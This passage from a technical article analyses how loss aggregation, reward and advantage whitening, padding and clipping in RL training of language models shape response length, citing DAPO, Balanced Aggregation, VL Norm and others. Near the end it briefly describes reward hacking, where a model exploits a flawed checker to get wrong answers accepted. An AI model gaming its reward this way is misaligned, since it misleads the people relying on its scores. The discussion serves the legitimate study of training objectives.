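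Averaging over a whole batch makes the dependence negligible. The *DAPO* run sampled 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, or 8,192 responses at a time, so no single response changes the total token count by much. However, the published formula averages within each group of 16 before averaging over prompts. This also gives less weight to each answer token when a prompt's answers are long, as sequence-mean aggregation does, whereas an average over the batch weights all tokens equally.

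Even with a batch-wide average, the denominator grows as responses get longer during training, so the updates shrink. *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that this slows learning late in training under both token-mean and sequence-mean aggregation. This is a weaker objection than the one about dependence within small groups, because an optimizer such as AdamW largely cancels slow changes in gradient size.

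### DAPO's case for equal token weights

*DAPO* gives two reasons for abandoning sequence-mean aggregation. Tokens in a good long response get too little weight for the model to learn the reasoning in it. If a long response contains problems such as gibberish or repetition, the penalty on each token is also too weak to stop the model from producing them. According to the paper, this weak penalty leads to an unhealthy increase in both response length and entropy, a measure of how varied the model's token choices are.

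The formulas for sequence-mean aggregation agree that long wrong answers gain probability relative to short wrong ones. *DAPO* reports that token-mean aggregation improved stability and made length grow more healthily, and its curves show lower entropy and shorter responses than before. The gain in accuracy was small. The researchers added their techniques one at a time and measured the score on AIME 2024:

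| Configuration | Score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| With truncated responses left out of the loss | 36 |
| With a higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| With a length penalty near the token limit | 41 |
| With token-mean aggregation | 42 |
| With only mixed groups kept | 50 |

A one-point gain on a test of 30 problems is weak evidence, even when the researchers average over 32 answers to each problem. The runs also took 16 parameter updates per batch of responses, so ratio clipping could remove tokens after the first update. The comparison therefore measures the effect of aggregation when data is reused and ratios are clipped, and can't isolate its effect on the policy gradient. The researchers added token-mean aggregation when the reward already included a length penalty, so they didn't measure how much aggregation improves accuracy without the penalty.

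### Whether the excess of wrong tokens is a bias

Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *EviRover*, where they trained an agent to locate and count objects in images with tools such as web search and cropping. They chose sequence-mean aggregation because they think a few very long outputs would otherwise dominate the update. The agent's outputs get longer when it repeats searches or makes failed attempts.

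Their argument begins with the fact that the advantages in a group add up to zero. Once each advantage is multiplied by the response's length, the total is generally not zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} L_i A_i = G\, \text{Cov}(L, A)$$

For the example group it is 600 − 1,100 = −500. Whenever longer responses tend to have lower advantages, the negative token weights add up to more than the positive ones. *Balanced Aggregation* makes the same objection and calls the effect sign-length coupling bias.

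The policy gradient has this imbalance too, because it adds up one term per token. If the goal is to maximize expected reward, the chain rule is the reason a longer attempt should get a proportionally larger update, though Fan and colleagues see no general reason why it should.

The disagreement comes from how a response's contribution is measured. Fan and colleagues use the average of its token gradients, so equal token weights appear to give long responses extra weight. The policy gradient uses the sum, so equal token weights give every response the same weight, and sequence-mean aggregation gives long responses too little.

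Changing the baseline can also remove the imbalance without changing the expected update. Suppose the trainer keeps equal token weights but subtracts the length-weighted mean reward, which in the example is 600/1,700, or about 0.35, instead of 0.5. Each correct token then has an advantage of about 0.65 and each wrong one about −0.35, so the totals are about 388 and −388. A baseline doesn't affect the expected gradient as long as its calculation leaves out the response's own reward and length, so an imbalance that a change of baseline can remove is not a bias in that gradient.

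Using the ordinary group mean as the baseline can still add noise to the update. If the squared size of a response's gradient grows in proportion to its length, the length-weighted mean reward is the baseline that minimizes the variance of the update. The extra noise from using the group mean is largest when lengths vary a lot and correlate with reward.

Fan and colleagues make a separate argument about variance. They treat each response's share of the tokens as its weight and calculate an effective number of responses,

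$$G_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i L_i\right)^2}{\sum_i L_i^2} = \frac{G}{1 + \text{CV}^2}$$

where CV is the coefficient of variation of response length. The four responses in the example are worth about 2.4. With the within-prompt variation of 1.10 measured for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a group of 16 would be worth about 7. For the distilled model, at 0.45, it would be worth about 13. These figures show how much a few responses can dominate, but they don't measure the noise itself, since a long response's average token gradient may be more precise than a short one's.

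Their last argument is that putting more weight on long wrong answers should increase entropy. A negative advantage lowers the probability of the sampled token and raises that of its alternatives, which makes the model's choices more varied if the sampled token was already likely. *DAPO*, however, reports that equal token weights reduced entropy. The two accounts need not conflict in every run, because penalizing gibberish makes unlikely tokens even less likely, while penalizing ordinary wrong reasoning also lowers the probability of likely ones.

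*EviRover* supports its choice of aggregation rule only with this derivation. The agent's scores rose considerably during reinforcement learning, but there is no matching token-mean run to compare them with, so it's unclear how much the aggregation rule contributed.

### A rule that balances correct and wrong tokens

*Balanced Aggregation* proposes a compromise that averages token losses separately over responses with positive advantages and responses with negative advantages. It then adds the two averages, each weighted by that side's share of the responses.

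In the example group, each token in a correct response gets a weight of +1/1,200, and each token in a wrong response gets −1/2,200. The weights total +0.5 for the correct responses and −0.5 for the wrong ones, as under sequence-mean aggregation, but tokens in C and D now have the same weight.

For 0/1 rewards, the new rule has a simple relation to the policy gradient. Let $N_+$ and $N_-$ be the numbers of tokens in correct and wrong responses, $N$ their sum, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The token weights are

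$$+\frac{\sigma}{N_+} = \frac{\sigma N}{N_+ N_-}\left(1 - \frac{N_+}{N}\right), \qquad -\frac{\sigma}{N_-} = \frac{\sigma N}{N_+ N_-}\left(0 - \frac{N_+}{N}\right)$$

The brackets contain the reward minus the length-weighted baseline, $N_+/N$. Balanced Aggregation therefore weights all tokens equally with this baseline and multiplies the result by one factor for the whole group. Any improvement over token-mean could come from lower variance rather than from correcting a bias.

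The rule isn't exactly unbiased, because a response's own length affects the baseline and the group factor. In a group of one correct and one incorrect response, the rule is identical to sequence-mean aggregation. Similarly, if only one response in a group of 16 is correct, its tokens get a weight inversely proportional to its length. The effect becomes small when the group has many correct and many incorrect responses.

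Another drawback is that opening words shared by all responses have a nonzero net weight. With equal token weights and the ordinary group mean, their net weight would be zero. In the example, a word that opens all four responses has a net weight of $2/1{,}200 - 2/2{,}200$, or about +1/1,320, so the update makes it more likely.

### The Balanced Aggregation experiments

The researchers compared the three rules on two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, with token limits of 2,048 and 8,192. They trained each model on two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k (about 17,000 problems) and Polaris (about 53,000). Every run sampled 16 responses for each of 128 prompts per batch and lasted 500 steps. All runs used the same advantage normalization and clipping, so only aggregation differed.

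The table shows average accuracy in percent on six benchmarks, five in mathematics and one in coding. Each cell gives the peak during training and then the score at the last step:

| Model and training set | Sequence-mean | Token-mean | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.0 / 33.6 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 / 31.7 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
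| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 / 44.8 | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

*Balanced Aggregation* reports that token-mean is better on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and sequence-mean is better on Qwen3-1.7B, but its numbers only partly support this. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, token-mean has higher peak and final scores on Polaris, but on DAPO-17k its peak is 0.2 points higher and its final score is lower. On Qwen3-1.7B, sequence-mean has higher peak and final scores on DAPO-17k, but its peak on Polaris is slightly lower.

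The evidence on stability is more consistent. Token-mean lost the most accuracy between its peak and the last step in all four settings. Its average loss was 3.7 points, compared with 2.6 for sequence-mean and 2.0 for Balanced Aggregation. Balanced Aggregation also had the best final score in three of the four settings. The paper gives one score per setting without error bars, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. Token-mean's drop of about five points on Qwen3-1.7B with each training set is harder to dismiss as noise.

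The paper explains the reversal with two length statistics. The first is the coefficient of variation of response length, which was larger for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Greater variation makes sequence-mean weights less equal, which should favour token-mean. The second is the gap in length between wrong and correct responses, which was generally larger for Qwen3-1.7B and should worsen the excess of negative token weights. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two models that also differ in size, prior training and token limit. Changing one length statistic at a time in a single model would be a better test.

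The researchers also plotted the policy loss of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which stayed well above zero under token-mean and close to zero under the other two rules. They take this as confirmation of the bias, but most of the pattern follows from the definitions. Before the first update on a batch, the token-mean loss is $-\sum_i A_i L_i / N$, or +0.29 for the example group, while the other two losses are exactly zero for any group. The plot confirms that wrong responses were longer than correct ones, but it can't show that their weight in the loss harmed training.

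None of the runs used a constant normalizer. The paper lists Dr. GRPO among the methods with token aggregation. Within one group, averaging over all tokens and dividing by a constant differ only in scale, but they weight groups differently when the groups' total lengths differ. The scores measure accuracy, so they don't show which rule made responses longer.

Under the earlier natural-gradient assumptions, Balanced Aggregation should leave the mean lengths of correct and wrong answers in the example group unchanged, because it gives every token in a correct response one weight and every token in a wrong response another. Overall length should then change only through the shift towards correct answers, falling by 2.5 tokens per percentage point, the same as with a constant. With sequence-mean aggregation, it should rise by 2.1 tokens per percentage point. The length pressure therefore depends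 on how a rule weights tokens within the correct responses and within the wrong ones, not on whether it balances the total weight of the two sides.

### Cutting variance with length weights

He and colleagues accept the policy gradient as the target and look for a less noisy way to estimate it. Their method is called VL Norm in one version of the paper and *ΔL Normalization* on Microsoft's publication page. They assume that each response's summed gradient $g_i$ is an independent estimate of the same policy gradient, with a variance proportional to the response's length. The combination with the lowest variance then uses the coefficients

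$$x_i = \frac{1}{M}\, \frac{L_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j L_j^{-\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha = 1$$

Smaller values of $\alpha$ give long responses more weight, and $\alpha = 0$ gives constant-normalizer aggregation. Because the coefficients always add up to $1/M$, He and colleagues conclude that the estimate is unbiased for any $\alpha$.

That conclusion would hold if the lengths were fixed in advance, but the model samples them, and a response's length can be correlated with its reward. In the example, a 100-token response is always the wrong answer C and a 300-token response is always correct. The expected gradient given the length therefore varies with length, so a coefficient that depends on length changes the direction of the overall expected gradient.

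With $\alpha = 1$, the coefficients in a group are proportional to $1/L_i$, just as under sequence-mean aggregation, so the two updates for that group are parallel. In the example, both make responses 2.1 tokens longer per percentage point. In large groups, the sum in the denominator hardly varies, so VL Norm approaches sequence-mean aggregation with a different learning rate and keeps the bias that Liu and colleagues wanted to remove.

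The variance assumption has better support. He et al. sampled 128 responses to a mathematics problem from Qwen2.5-7B, calculated each response's gradient in part of the last layer, and measured its squared distance from the average gradient. The squared distance grew roughly in proportion to response length. Under their assumptions, using inverse-length weights instead of equal ones would reduce the noise, relative to the size of the expected update, by about 27% in the example group.

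The experiment measured how the gradient's noise depends on response length, but not how its useful part does. If every token contributed equally to the useful part on average, a longer response would carry more signal as well as more noise, and weighting all tokens equally would give the best signal-to-noise ratio. So the ranking of the rules by relative noise depends on an untested assumption about how the useful part varies with length.

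Their training runs are nevertheless the most useful comparison of aggregation rules here, because all the versions in the next table divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. This isolates the constant normalizer from the other change in Dr. GRPO. The scores are the best average accuracy reached during training, in percent, with a limit of 3,072 tokens:

| Rule | Countdown, 3B | Countdown, 7B | Mathematics, 3B | Mathematics, 7B |
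|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-mean | 81.1 | 82.7 | 50.9 | 57.3 |
| Token-mean | 80.0 | 80.4 | 50.5 | 57.8 |
| Constant | 78.1 | 79.0 | 50.2 | 57.6 |
| VL Norm, $\alpha = 1$ | 84.7 | 82.1 | 50.6 | 59.0 |

On the Countdown arithmetic puzzle, the constant normalizer did worst, trailing sequence-mean by 3.0 and 3.7 points. On mathematics problems, the three older rules were within one point of each other. An unbiased expected gradient therefore didn't guarantee higher accuracy.

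He and colleagues attribute the Countdown results to responses that run past the token limit and dominate the gradient when every token has equal weight. Entropy typically spiked during Countdown training with token-mean and with division by the constant, often as accuracy suddenly dropped. It stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 with VL Norm. These entropy results fit Fan and colleagues' account better than *DAPO*'s, but He and colleagues saw no clear difference in entropy on mathematics problems.

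VL Norm's own gain is harder to explain by lower variance. Within a group, it has the same relative weights as sequence-mean and, by He and colleagues' formula, the same relative noise. Its 3.6-point lead on Countdown with the 3B model must therefore come from how much different groups or training steps count, or from chance. With the 7B model, sequence-mean was slightly ahead.

The paper also tested VL Norm inside the full DAPO method on Countdown with the 3B model. With VL Norm, the model reached DAPO's final accuracy of 86.6% after 375 steps instead of 1,000. In the same comparison, dropping truncated responses from the loss produced the longest responses, and penalizing length near the limit produced the shortest. The long responses match the earlier calculation for response D, where dropping a truncated wrong answer from the loss reversed the length pressure.

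### How micro-batches change the rule

A setting called "token-mean" doesn't fully determine each token's weight. A batch of long responses seldom fits in a processor's memory, so trainers split it into micro-batches and combine their gradients. If the code averages over the tokens in each micro-batch and then averages the micro-batches equally, a token's weight depends on which responses share its micro-batch.

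The example group shows how much can change, again with advantages of +1 and −1:

| Micro-batches | Token of A | Token of B | Token of C | Token of D | Tokens per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | +1/1,700 | +1/1,700 | −1/1,700 | −1/1,700 | −2.5 |
| A with B, C with D | +1/1,200 | +1/1,200 | −1/2,200 | −1/2,200 | −2.5 |
| A with C, B with D | +1/800 | +1/2,600 | −1/800 | −1/2,600 | −0.1 |
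| Each alone | +1/1,200 | +1/1,200 | −1/400 | −1/4,000 | +2.1 |

With one response per micro-batch, token-mean becomes sequence-mean, and the update makes responses longer instead of shorter. If one micro-batch contains all the correct responses and the other contains all the wrong ones, the result is Balanced Aggregation. The last column again shows a natural-gradient step computed as if the group contained every response the model can give.

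A trainer can avoid this by first counting the tokens in the whole batch, then summing the losses in each micro-batch and dividing each sum by that count. The result is the same however the batch is split. The same problem and solution apply when several processors each handle part of a batch. Packing micro-batches with similar numbers of tokens also reduces the problem. A constant normalizer avoids it as long as the code divides summed losses by the same number everywhere.

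Library defaults also change. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues found that verl's PPO loss divided by response length. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) describes token-mean as verl's default. Two runs with the same library and algorithm name can therefore use different aggregation rules. Even the same aggregation setting can give different token weights if the micro-batch size differs.

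## Whitening and clipping of rewards and advantages

Whitening a set of values means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Subtracting a mean from every token's reward creates a bonus or penalty for each token the model writes, but subtracting a mean from every token's advantage doesn't change the average update unless the loss also divides by response length. Clipping rewards can remove a length penalty that still appears to be present in the training log.

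### Subtracting a mean from every token's reward

When PPO trains a model on human preferences, each token usually has its own reward. In the version that Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, write out, every token has a KL penalty, and the last token also has the reward model's score. The return of a response is the sum of its token rewards. If a trainer subtracts the same mean $m$ from each of them, the return becomes

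$$R'(o) = R(o) - m\,|o|$$

The total amount subtracted depends on the length of the response, unlike with an ordinary baseline, and the deductions stop once the model generates the end token. In a large batch, $m$ hardly varies from one sample to the next, so the operation is nearly equivalent to giving each response the reward $R - m|o|$.

Suppose every response has 100 tokens, a KL penalty of 0.02 per token and a final score of −3. The rewards add up to −5, so the mean per token is −0.05. Subtracting this mean gives every token except the last a reward of −0.02 + 0.05 = +0.03, which favors longer answers. With a final score of +3, the rewards add up to +1 and the mean is +0.01. Every token except the last then gets −0.02 − 0.01 = −0.03, which favors shorter answers.

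The KL penalty drops out of this result. With a penalty of $k$ per token, a mean score $\bar{S}$ and a mean length $\bar{L}$, the mean token reward is $m = \bar{S}/\bar{L} - k$, and an ordinary token earns

$$-k - m = -\frac{\bar{S}}{\bar{L}}$$

The direction of the incentive therefore depends only on whether the average score is above or below zero. A reward model's zero is arbitrary, because training on pairs of answers determines only the differences between scores. Adding a constant to every score normally leaves the expected update unchanged, but when the trainer subtracts the mean token reward, it changes the value of each extra token.

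The effect can be large. In the four-response group, with rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong answers and no KL penalty, the mean token reward is 2/1,700. Subtracting it from every token's reward changes the equal-weight length pressure from −62.5 to −200. If the checker instead returned 0 for correct and −1 for wrong answers, subtracting the mean would change the pressure from −62.5 to +75.

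### Adding the mean back

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, describe code that avoids part of this problem. They reproduced OpenAI's earlier work on summarizing Reddit posts and documented the details that affect such runs. In the original code, one function whitens both rewards and advantages. For advantages it removes the mean, but for rewards it adds the mean back after dividing by the standard deviation $s$:

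$$x' = \frac{x - m}{s} + m$$

Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the derivation above suggests a reason. Removing the mean would make the average token reward zero, however good or bad the responses were.

In the code, `shift_mean=False` adds the mean back, although one sentence in the paper attributes that behaviour to `shift_mean=True`.

Adding the mean back doesn't fully remove the length incentive, because the code subtracts $m$ before the division and adds it afterwards. Compared with dividing alone, every token has an extra reward of $m(1 - 1/s)$. In both 100-token cases, $s$ is about 0.30, and an ordinary token earns:

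| Treatment of token rewards | Score −3 | Score +3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Subtract the mean | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Subtract the mean and divide by $s$ | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| The same, then add the mean back | +0.05 | −0.09 |
| Divide by $s$ only | −0.07 | −0.07 |

With a score of −3, the incentive for longer answers remains after the code adds the mean back. Only the last row keeps the original balance between the score and the KL penalty.

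Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with and without reward whitening. With whitening, the summaries were shorter, and the GPT-3.5 judge preferred them less often. At similar summary lengths, the models performed about equally well. The judge's preference for PPO summaries also rose with length, so the lower preference rate probably reflects shorter summaries more than worse writing.

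The leftover term could explain the shortening if the average token reward was positive and $s$ was below 1. This is plausible late in training, when scores are high. In one completion that Huang and colleagues show, the final score was 4.50, and summaries had at most 53 tokens. Dividing by $s$ is a less likely cause, because the later whitening of advantages cancels any common scale. It could still affect the value network, because the code limits how far the network's predictions can move per update to a fixed distance. The experiment switched the whole operation on or off, so it doesn't separate these explanations.

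This result comes from an older kind of run and doesn't apply to GRPO with one score per response, which has no token rewards to whiten. The issue remains for PPO, where functions such as the one in verl still compute advantages from token-level rewards, and for newer methods that penalize individual tokens.

### Subtracting a mean from every token's advantage

Advantage whitening acts one step later. When the loss sums over tokens, subtracting a number $\mu$ from every token's advantage is the same as raising a constant baseline by $\mu$, so it doesn't change the expected update, however long the responses are.

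The same subtraction has a different effect on rewards because a token's return is the sum of the rewards from that token onward. Subtracting $m$ from every reward lowers the return by $m$ times the number of tokens in that sum, and the model's choice of token influences that number. Subtracting $\mu$ from every advantage lowers each token's advantage by $\mu$, regardless of how many tokens follow.

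If the loss divides each response by its length, subtracting $\mu$ contributes $-\mu\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[1/|o|]$ to the expected policy gradient, as any constant baseline would. This favours longer responses when $\mu$ is positive and shorter ones when it is negative. In the example group, it adds $0.88\mu$ to the length pressure.

Whether advantage whitening affects length depends on what the loss is divided by. Brown and colleagues note that advantages are whitened in TRL's PPO trainer, where this step is described as important. Their pseudocode for PPO divides the loss by the number of tokens in the minibatch, so subtracting the mean advantage has almost no effect on expected length if the minibatch is large. The versions of TRL and verl that Liu and colleagues examined divided each response's loss by its length, so the same whitening would have added a length pressure.

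These results hold for on-policy updates and treat $\mu$ as a fixed number. When a trainer takes several steps on one batch, subtracting a mean can also flip the sign of an advantage and so change which ratio limit applies. Dividing by the standard deviation of a large batch only changes the step size, unlike dividing by each group's standard deviation, which changes the relative weight of prompts.

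Clipping extreme advantages works similarly with 0/1 rewards. If one response in a group of 16 is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 3.87 and the others about −0.26. Clipping at 2 would lower the first value and leave the second unchanged. Correct answers would still share one value and wrong answers another, so clipping amounts to rescaling the group's advantages and shifting them by a constant. Apart from sampling effects, this only gives such prompts less weight when the loss sums over tokens, but the shift also affects response length when the loss divides by it.

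### A baseline averaged over tokens

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LegalOne*, argue that the usual baseline has a length bias. They trained a family of models for Chinese law with DAPO, but replaced the mean reward over responses, $b_1$, with a mean over tokens:

$$b_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i, \qquad b_2 = \frac{\sum_i L_i R_i}{\sum_i L_i}$$

The token mean $b_2$ is the length-weighted baseline from the previous section. In the example group, it is about 0.35 instead of 0.5. Whitening subtracts the mean of a group's token advantages, which has the same effect as switching the baseline from $b_1$ to $b_2$.

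According to Li and colleagues, $b_1$ penalizes long wrong answers too heavily and rewards long correct ones too much, while $b_2$ keeps the advantage unbiased. Individual advantages do differ this way. In the example, D's penalty is 0.5 with $b_1$ and 0.353 with $b_2$. However, switching baselines shifts every advantage in the group by the same amount, which doesn't affect the expected update when token losses are summed.

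The paper's own proof leads to the same conclusion. It shows that a baseline adds nothing to the expected policy gradient as long as it is constant with respect to the sampled token. The proof applies to $b_1$ as well as $b_2$, so if it is right, the expected gradient had no length bias for the new baseline to remove.

The choice of baseline does matter when the loss divides by response length. The table gives the change in mean length per percentage point of success rate, with both baselines treated as fixed numbers:

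| Loss aggregation | Mean over responses, $b_1$ | Mean over tokens, $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant normalizer | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Sequence-mean | +2.1 | +1.0 |

Even with sequence-mean aggregation, $b_2$ removes only part of the difference from the policy gradient. DAPO normally uses token-mean aggregation, so the sequence-mean case gives little support to the claim about *LegalOne*.

In small groups, $b_2$ introduces its own length effect. The proof assumes that the baseline is independent of the sampled token, but $b_2$ is computed partly from the response's own reward and length. A long response pulls $b_2$ towards its own reward, which brings its advantage closer to zero. In a group of only A and C, the wrong answer C has an advantage of −0.75, but if the much longer wrong answer D replaces C, D's advantage is only −0.23.

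With a constant normalizer and groups drawn from the four example responses, mean length would fall by 0.2 tokens per percentage point in groups of two and by 1.3 in groups of four. With $b_1$, it would fall by 2.5 tokens at any group size, because including a response's own reward only shrinks the update by a fixed factor. Li and colleagues define $b_2$ over a batch, and this effect is negligible when the batch is large.

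Their argument about variance is stronger, though it depends on the same assumption as before, that the squared size of a response's gradient is proportional to the response's length. In the example, their measure of noise, $\sum_i L_i (R_i - b)^2$, is 425 with $b_1$ and 388 with $b_2$, about 9% lower.

The experiments don't test the baseline $b_2$ separately. Adding the whole reinforcement learning stage raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a Chinese legal examination benchmark from 56.37 to 62.36. That stage also introduced five new tasks with different rewards and output limits, and some of the later tasks mildly reward more detailed arguments. So neither the gain nor a change in answer length would show what $b_2$ contributed.

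### Padding in the mean and standard deviation

Trainers pad the responses in a batch to the same length and normally mask the padding out of the loss, but they may calculate the mean and standard deviation used for whitening before applying the mask. The whitening function printed in Huang et al. takes no mask, so its mean and standard deviation include any padding in the input.

For token rewards, this makes the length incentive depend on the width of the array. Take the 100-token responses with a score of −3 again, and fill the padding with zeros:

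| Width of the array | Mean token reward | Ordinary token after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| 250 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 500 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The longest response in a batch often sets the width, so a single long response can change the reward for every token in the batch. The length incentive arises because the code counts padding in the mean but drops it from the return. If the code also kept the padded positions in each response's return, every response would lose the same amount, $m$ times the full width, and the incentive would disappear.

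Padding does less harm in advantage whitening. It changes the mean and standard deviation, but when the loss is a sum over tokens, a different mean doesn't affect the expected update and a different standard deviation only changes the step size.

*Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and Hu, 2026) documents a run in which padding entered the calculation. The method reduces the length penalty on steps that set up the reasoning and increases it on exact repetitions. A correct response with a score of 1 has a reward of 1.1 on unpenalized tokens. On penalized tokens, the reward is lower by 0.1 times the response's length divided by the array's width. The method multiplies this reduction by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, which changes the raw reward by at most about 0.01.

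The trainer then normalizes the rewards at each token position across the four responses to a prompt. Responses that have already ended still count, because the code fills their padding with the reward they would have had without a penalty. The mask removes the padded positions only after the normalization.

Suppose all four responses are correct and three have ended, while the fourth is still running at a penalized position. The rewards at that position are 1.1 three times and $1.1 - \delta$ once. Their mean is $1.1 - \delta/4$ and their sample standard deviation is $\delta/2$, so the running response has an advantage of

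$$\frac{-\tfrac{3}{4}\delta}{\tfrac{1}{2}\delta} = -1.5$$

The size of the penalty cancels, as it does when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so reducing the penalty by 10% because the step is useful reasoning would make no difference at this position. Without the padding, this position would have only one reward and nothing to compare it with.

In a mixed group, most of the spread in rewards comes from correctness. With two correct and two wrong responses and a reward of 0 for wrong answers, the standard deviation is about 0.64, so a change of 0.01 in the raw reward moves an advantage by only about 0.016. Chen and colleagues also filtered groups during training, which may have removed some of the groups where every response was correct.

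Counting finished responses can work when every token of a response has the same reward, because filling the padding with that reward gives the usual GRPO comparison with the whole group. It's a problem here because the tokens of the response still running have a length penalty and the padding doesn't.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changing one reward can alter the advantages of other responses in the group. Their main version's responses averaged 6,963 tokens, 3.13% fewer than the 7,188 of a baseline that used token-level length penalties, with almost the same accuracy. They didn't test a version that left padding out of the mean and standard deviation, so it's unknown how much of the length change came from including padding.

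### Clipping rewards

Reward clipping replaces values outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. If the trainer clips a total reward that includes a length penalty, the penalty has no further effect once the total reaches the lower limit.

Suppose the reward in the example group is correctness minus 0.001 per token, with a lower limit of −0.5. A wrong answer reaches the limit at 500 tokens, and further tokens don't reduce its reward. Response D gets −0.5 instead of −1, and the equal-weight length pressure weakens from −179 to −107.5. If the trainer clipped only the correctness score and subtracted the length penalty afterwards, the pressure would stay at −179.

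The logged values depend on whether the software records them before or after clipping. If it records each component before clipping, the average length penalty is −0.425, which suggests that D received the full penalty. If it records only the clipped total, the average is 0.2, with no sign of clipping. If it records both, the clipping is visible because the components add up to 0.075 on average instead of 0.2.

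DeepSpeed-Chat, an open-source system for training with human feedback, clips the reward model's score to a symmetric range, set by `clip_reward_value`, before adding it to the KL penalties, which are not clipped. *Compute_rewards in PPO*, a bug report by CZH-THU about the position that receives the final score, quotes the function that does this.

A long response in this system therefore continues to accumulate KL penalties after its score has reached the lower limit. The upper limit also caps a good answer's score while the penalties keep growing with length. With an upper limit of 5 and an average penalty of 0.02 per token, the penalties cancel the highest possible score at 250 tokens. A log of only the reward model's raw scores would show neither effect.

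Replacing a score with a fixed value raises a similar problem. Huang and colleagues describe a rule that gives a response a score of −1 if it doesn't produce an end token within the limit. They expect this to encourage short summaries, but it does so only if finished summaries usually score above −1. In two examples they print, summaries from the model before reinforcement learning scored −3.4 and −4.0, so an unfinished summary would have scored higher. The PPO model's summaries of the same posts scored 2.9 and 1.3, so by then the rule did discourage reaching the limit.

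Brown and colleagues' pseudocode instead subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any response that reaches the maximum length. This lowers the score whether the response is good or bad, so the direction of the incentive doesn't depend on the reward model's zero point.

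## Probability-ratio clipping and sequence-level ratios

Ratio clipping drops tokens or whole responses from an update once their probabilities have moved too far since sampling. It can make answers longer or shorter, depending on what it drops. The best evidence of an effect on length comes from a method that clips whole responses. One model's answers became much shorter when it was trained with this method, but longer when it was trained with GRPO. For the usual token-level clipping, researchers have mostly measured accuracy, entropy or numerical stability rather than length.

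### Which tokens the clip removes

After the first update on a batch, the clip sets a token's weight to zero if its probability ratio is above the upper limit, $1+\varepsilon$, in a correct answer or below the lower limit, $1-\varepsilon$, in a wrong one. This rule treats correct and wrong answers differently, even though it looks symmetrical.

The remaining tokens are weighted by their ratio. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this factor can't exceed $1+\varepsilon$ when the advantage is positive, but has no upper limit when the advantage is negative. If a token in a wrong answer has become three times as likely since sampling, it gets three times its original penalty.

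Clipping also lets likely tokens gain more probability than unlikely ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping removes its gradient, while a token at 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. A token above about 0.83 can never reach the upper limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Exploration vs Exploitation* how this can favour responses the model already tends to give. Any token can reach the lower limit, and one that starts at 0.9 does so at 0.72.

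The same reasoning applies to the token that ends a response. Suppose a correct answer ends at a point where the model stops only 5% of the time. Clipping soon removes that end token from the update, but would never remove one at a point where the model stops 90% of the time. Token-level clipping may therefore reinforce the model's usual stopping points, whether these make answers long or short. This is inferred from the formula and is not a measured result.

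### Clipping as a correction to the objective

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, write the clipped objective as the unclipped one plus a correction. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check.) Let $X_{i,t} = \rho_{i,t} A_{i,t} / (G N_i)$ be one token's contribution to the unclipped objective, and let the switch $c_{i,t}$ be 0 for a clipped token and 1 otherwise. Then

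$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{clip}} = \mathcal{J} + \Delta\mathcal{J}, \qquad \Delta\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i,t} X_{i,t}\,(c_{i,t} - 1)\Big]$$

The correction subtracts the contribution of every clipped token. Dong and colleagues define the clipped set as all tokens outside the interval, whatever the sign of the advantage. The actual clipping rule removes fewer tokens, because it keeps those whose probability ratio has moved in the wrong direction for their advantage. The formula gives the correct gradient if the switch follows the actual rule and is held fixed during differentiation.

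They call the result objective-level hacking. The token weights distort the objective by adding an unintended term, which the optimizer increases along with the intended one. This can happen even with a perfect checker, whereas in reward hacking the model exploits a flaw in the checker, such as a wrong answer that it accepts. Clipping is one source of such distortions.

First-order length pressure is linear in the update, so the decomposition also applies to length pressure without further assumptions. The pressure of a clipped update equals the unclipped pressure minus the pressure from the removed tokens. In the example group, clipping D would change the equal-weight pressure from −62.5 to +9.4, just as dropping it for truncation did. Removing C, the short wrong answer, would strengthen the pressure towards shorter answers to −103.1.

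### The runs on Qwen3-30B-A3B

Dong and colleagues used this framework to explain why training can become unstable. Trainers usually generate responses with one program and compute updates with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The gap can grow during training even though both programs have the same parameters. Dong and colleagues measured the gap as the standard deviation of the ratio between the two probabilities over all tokens in a step.

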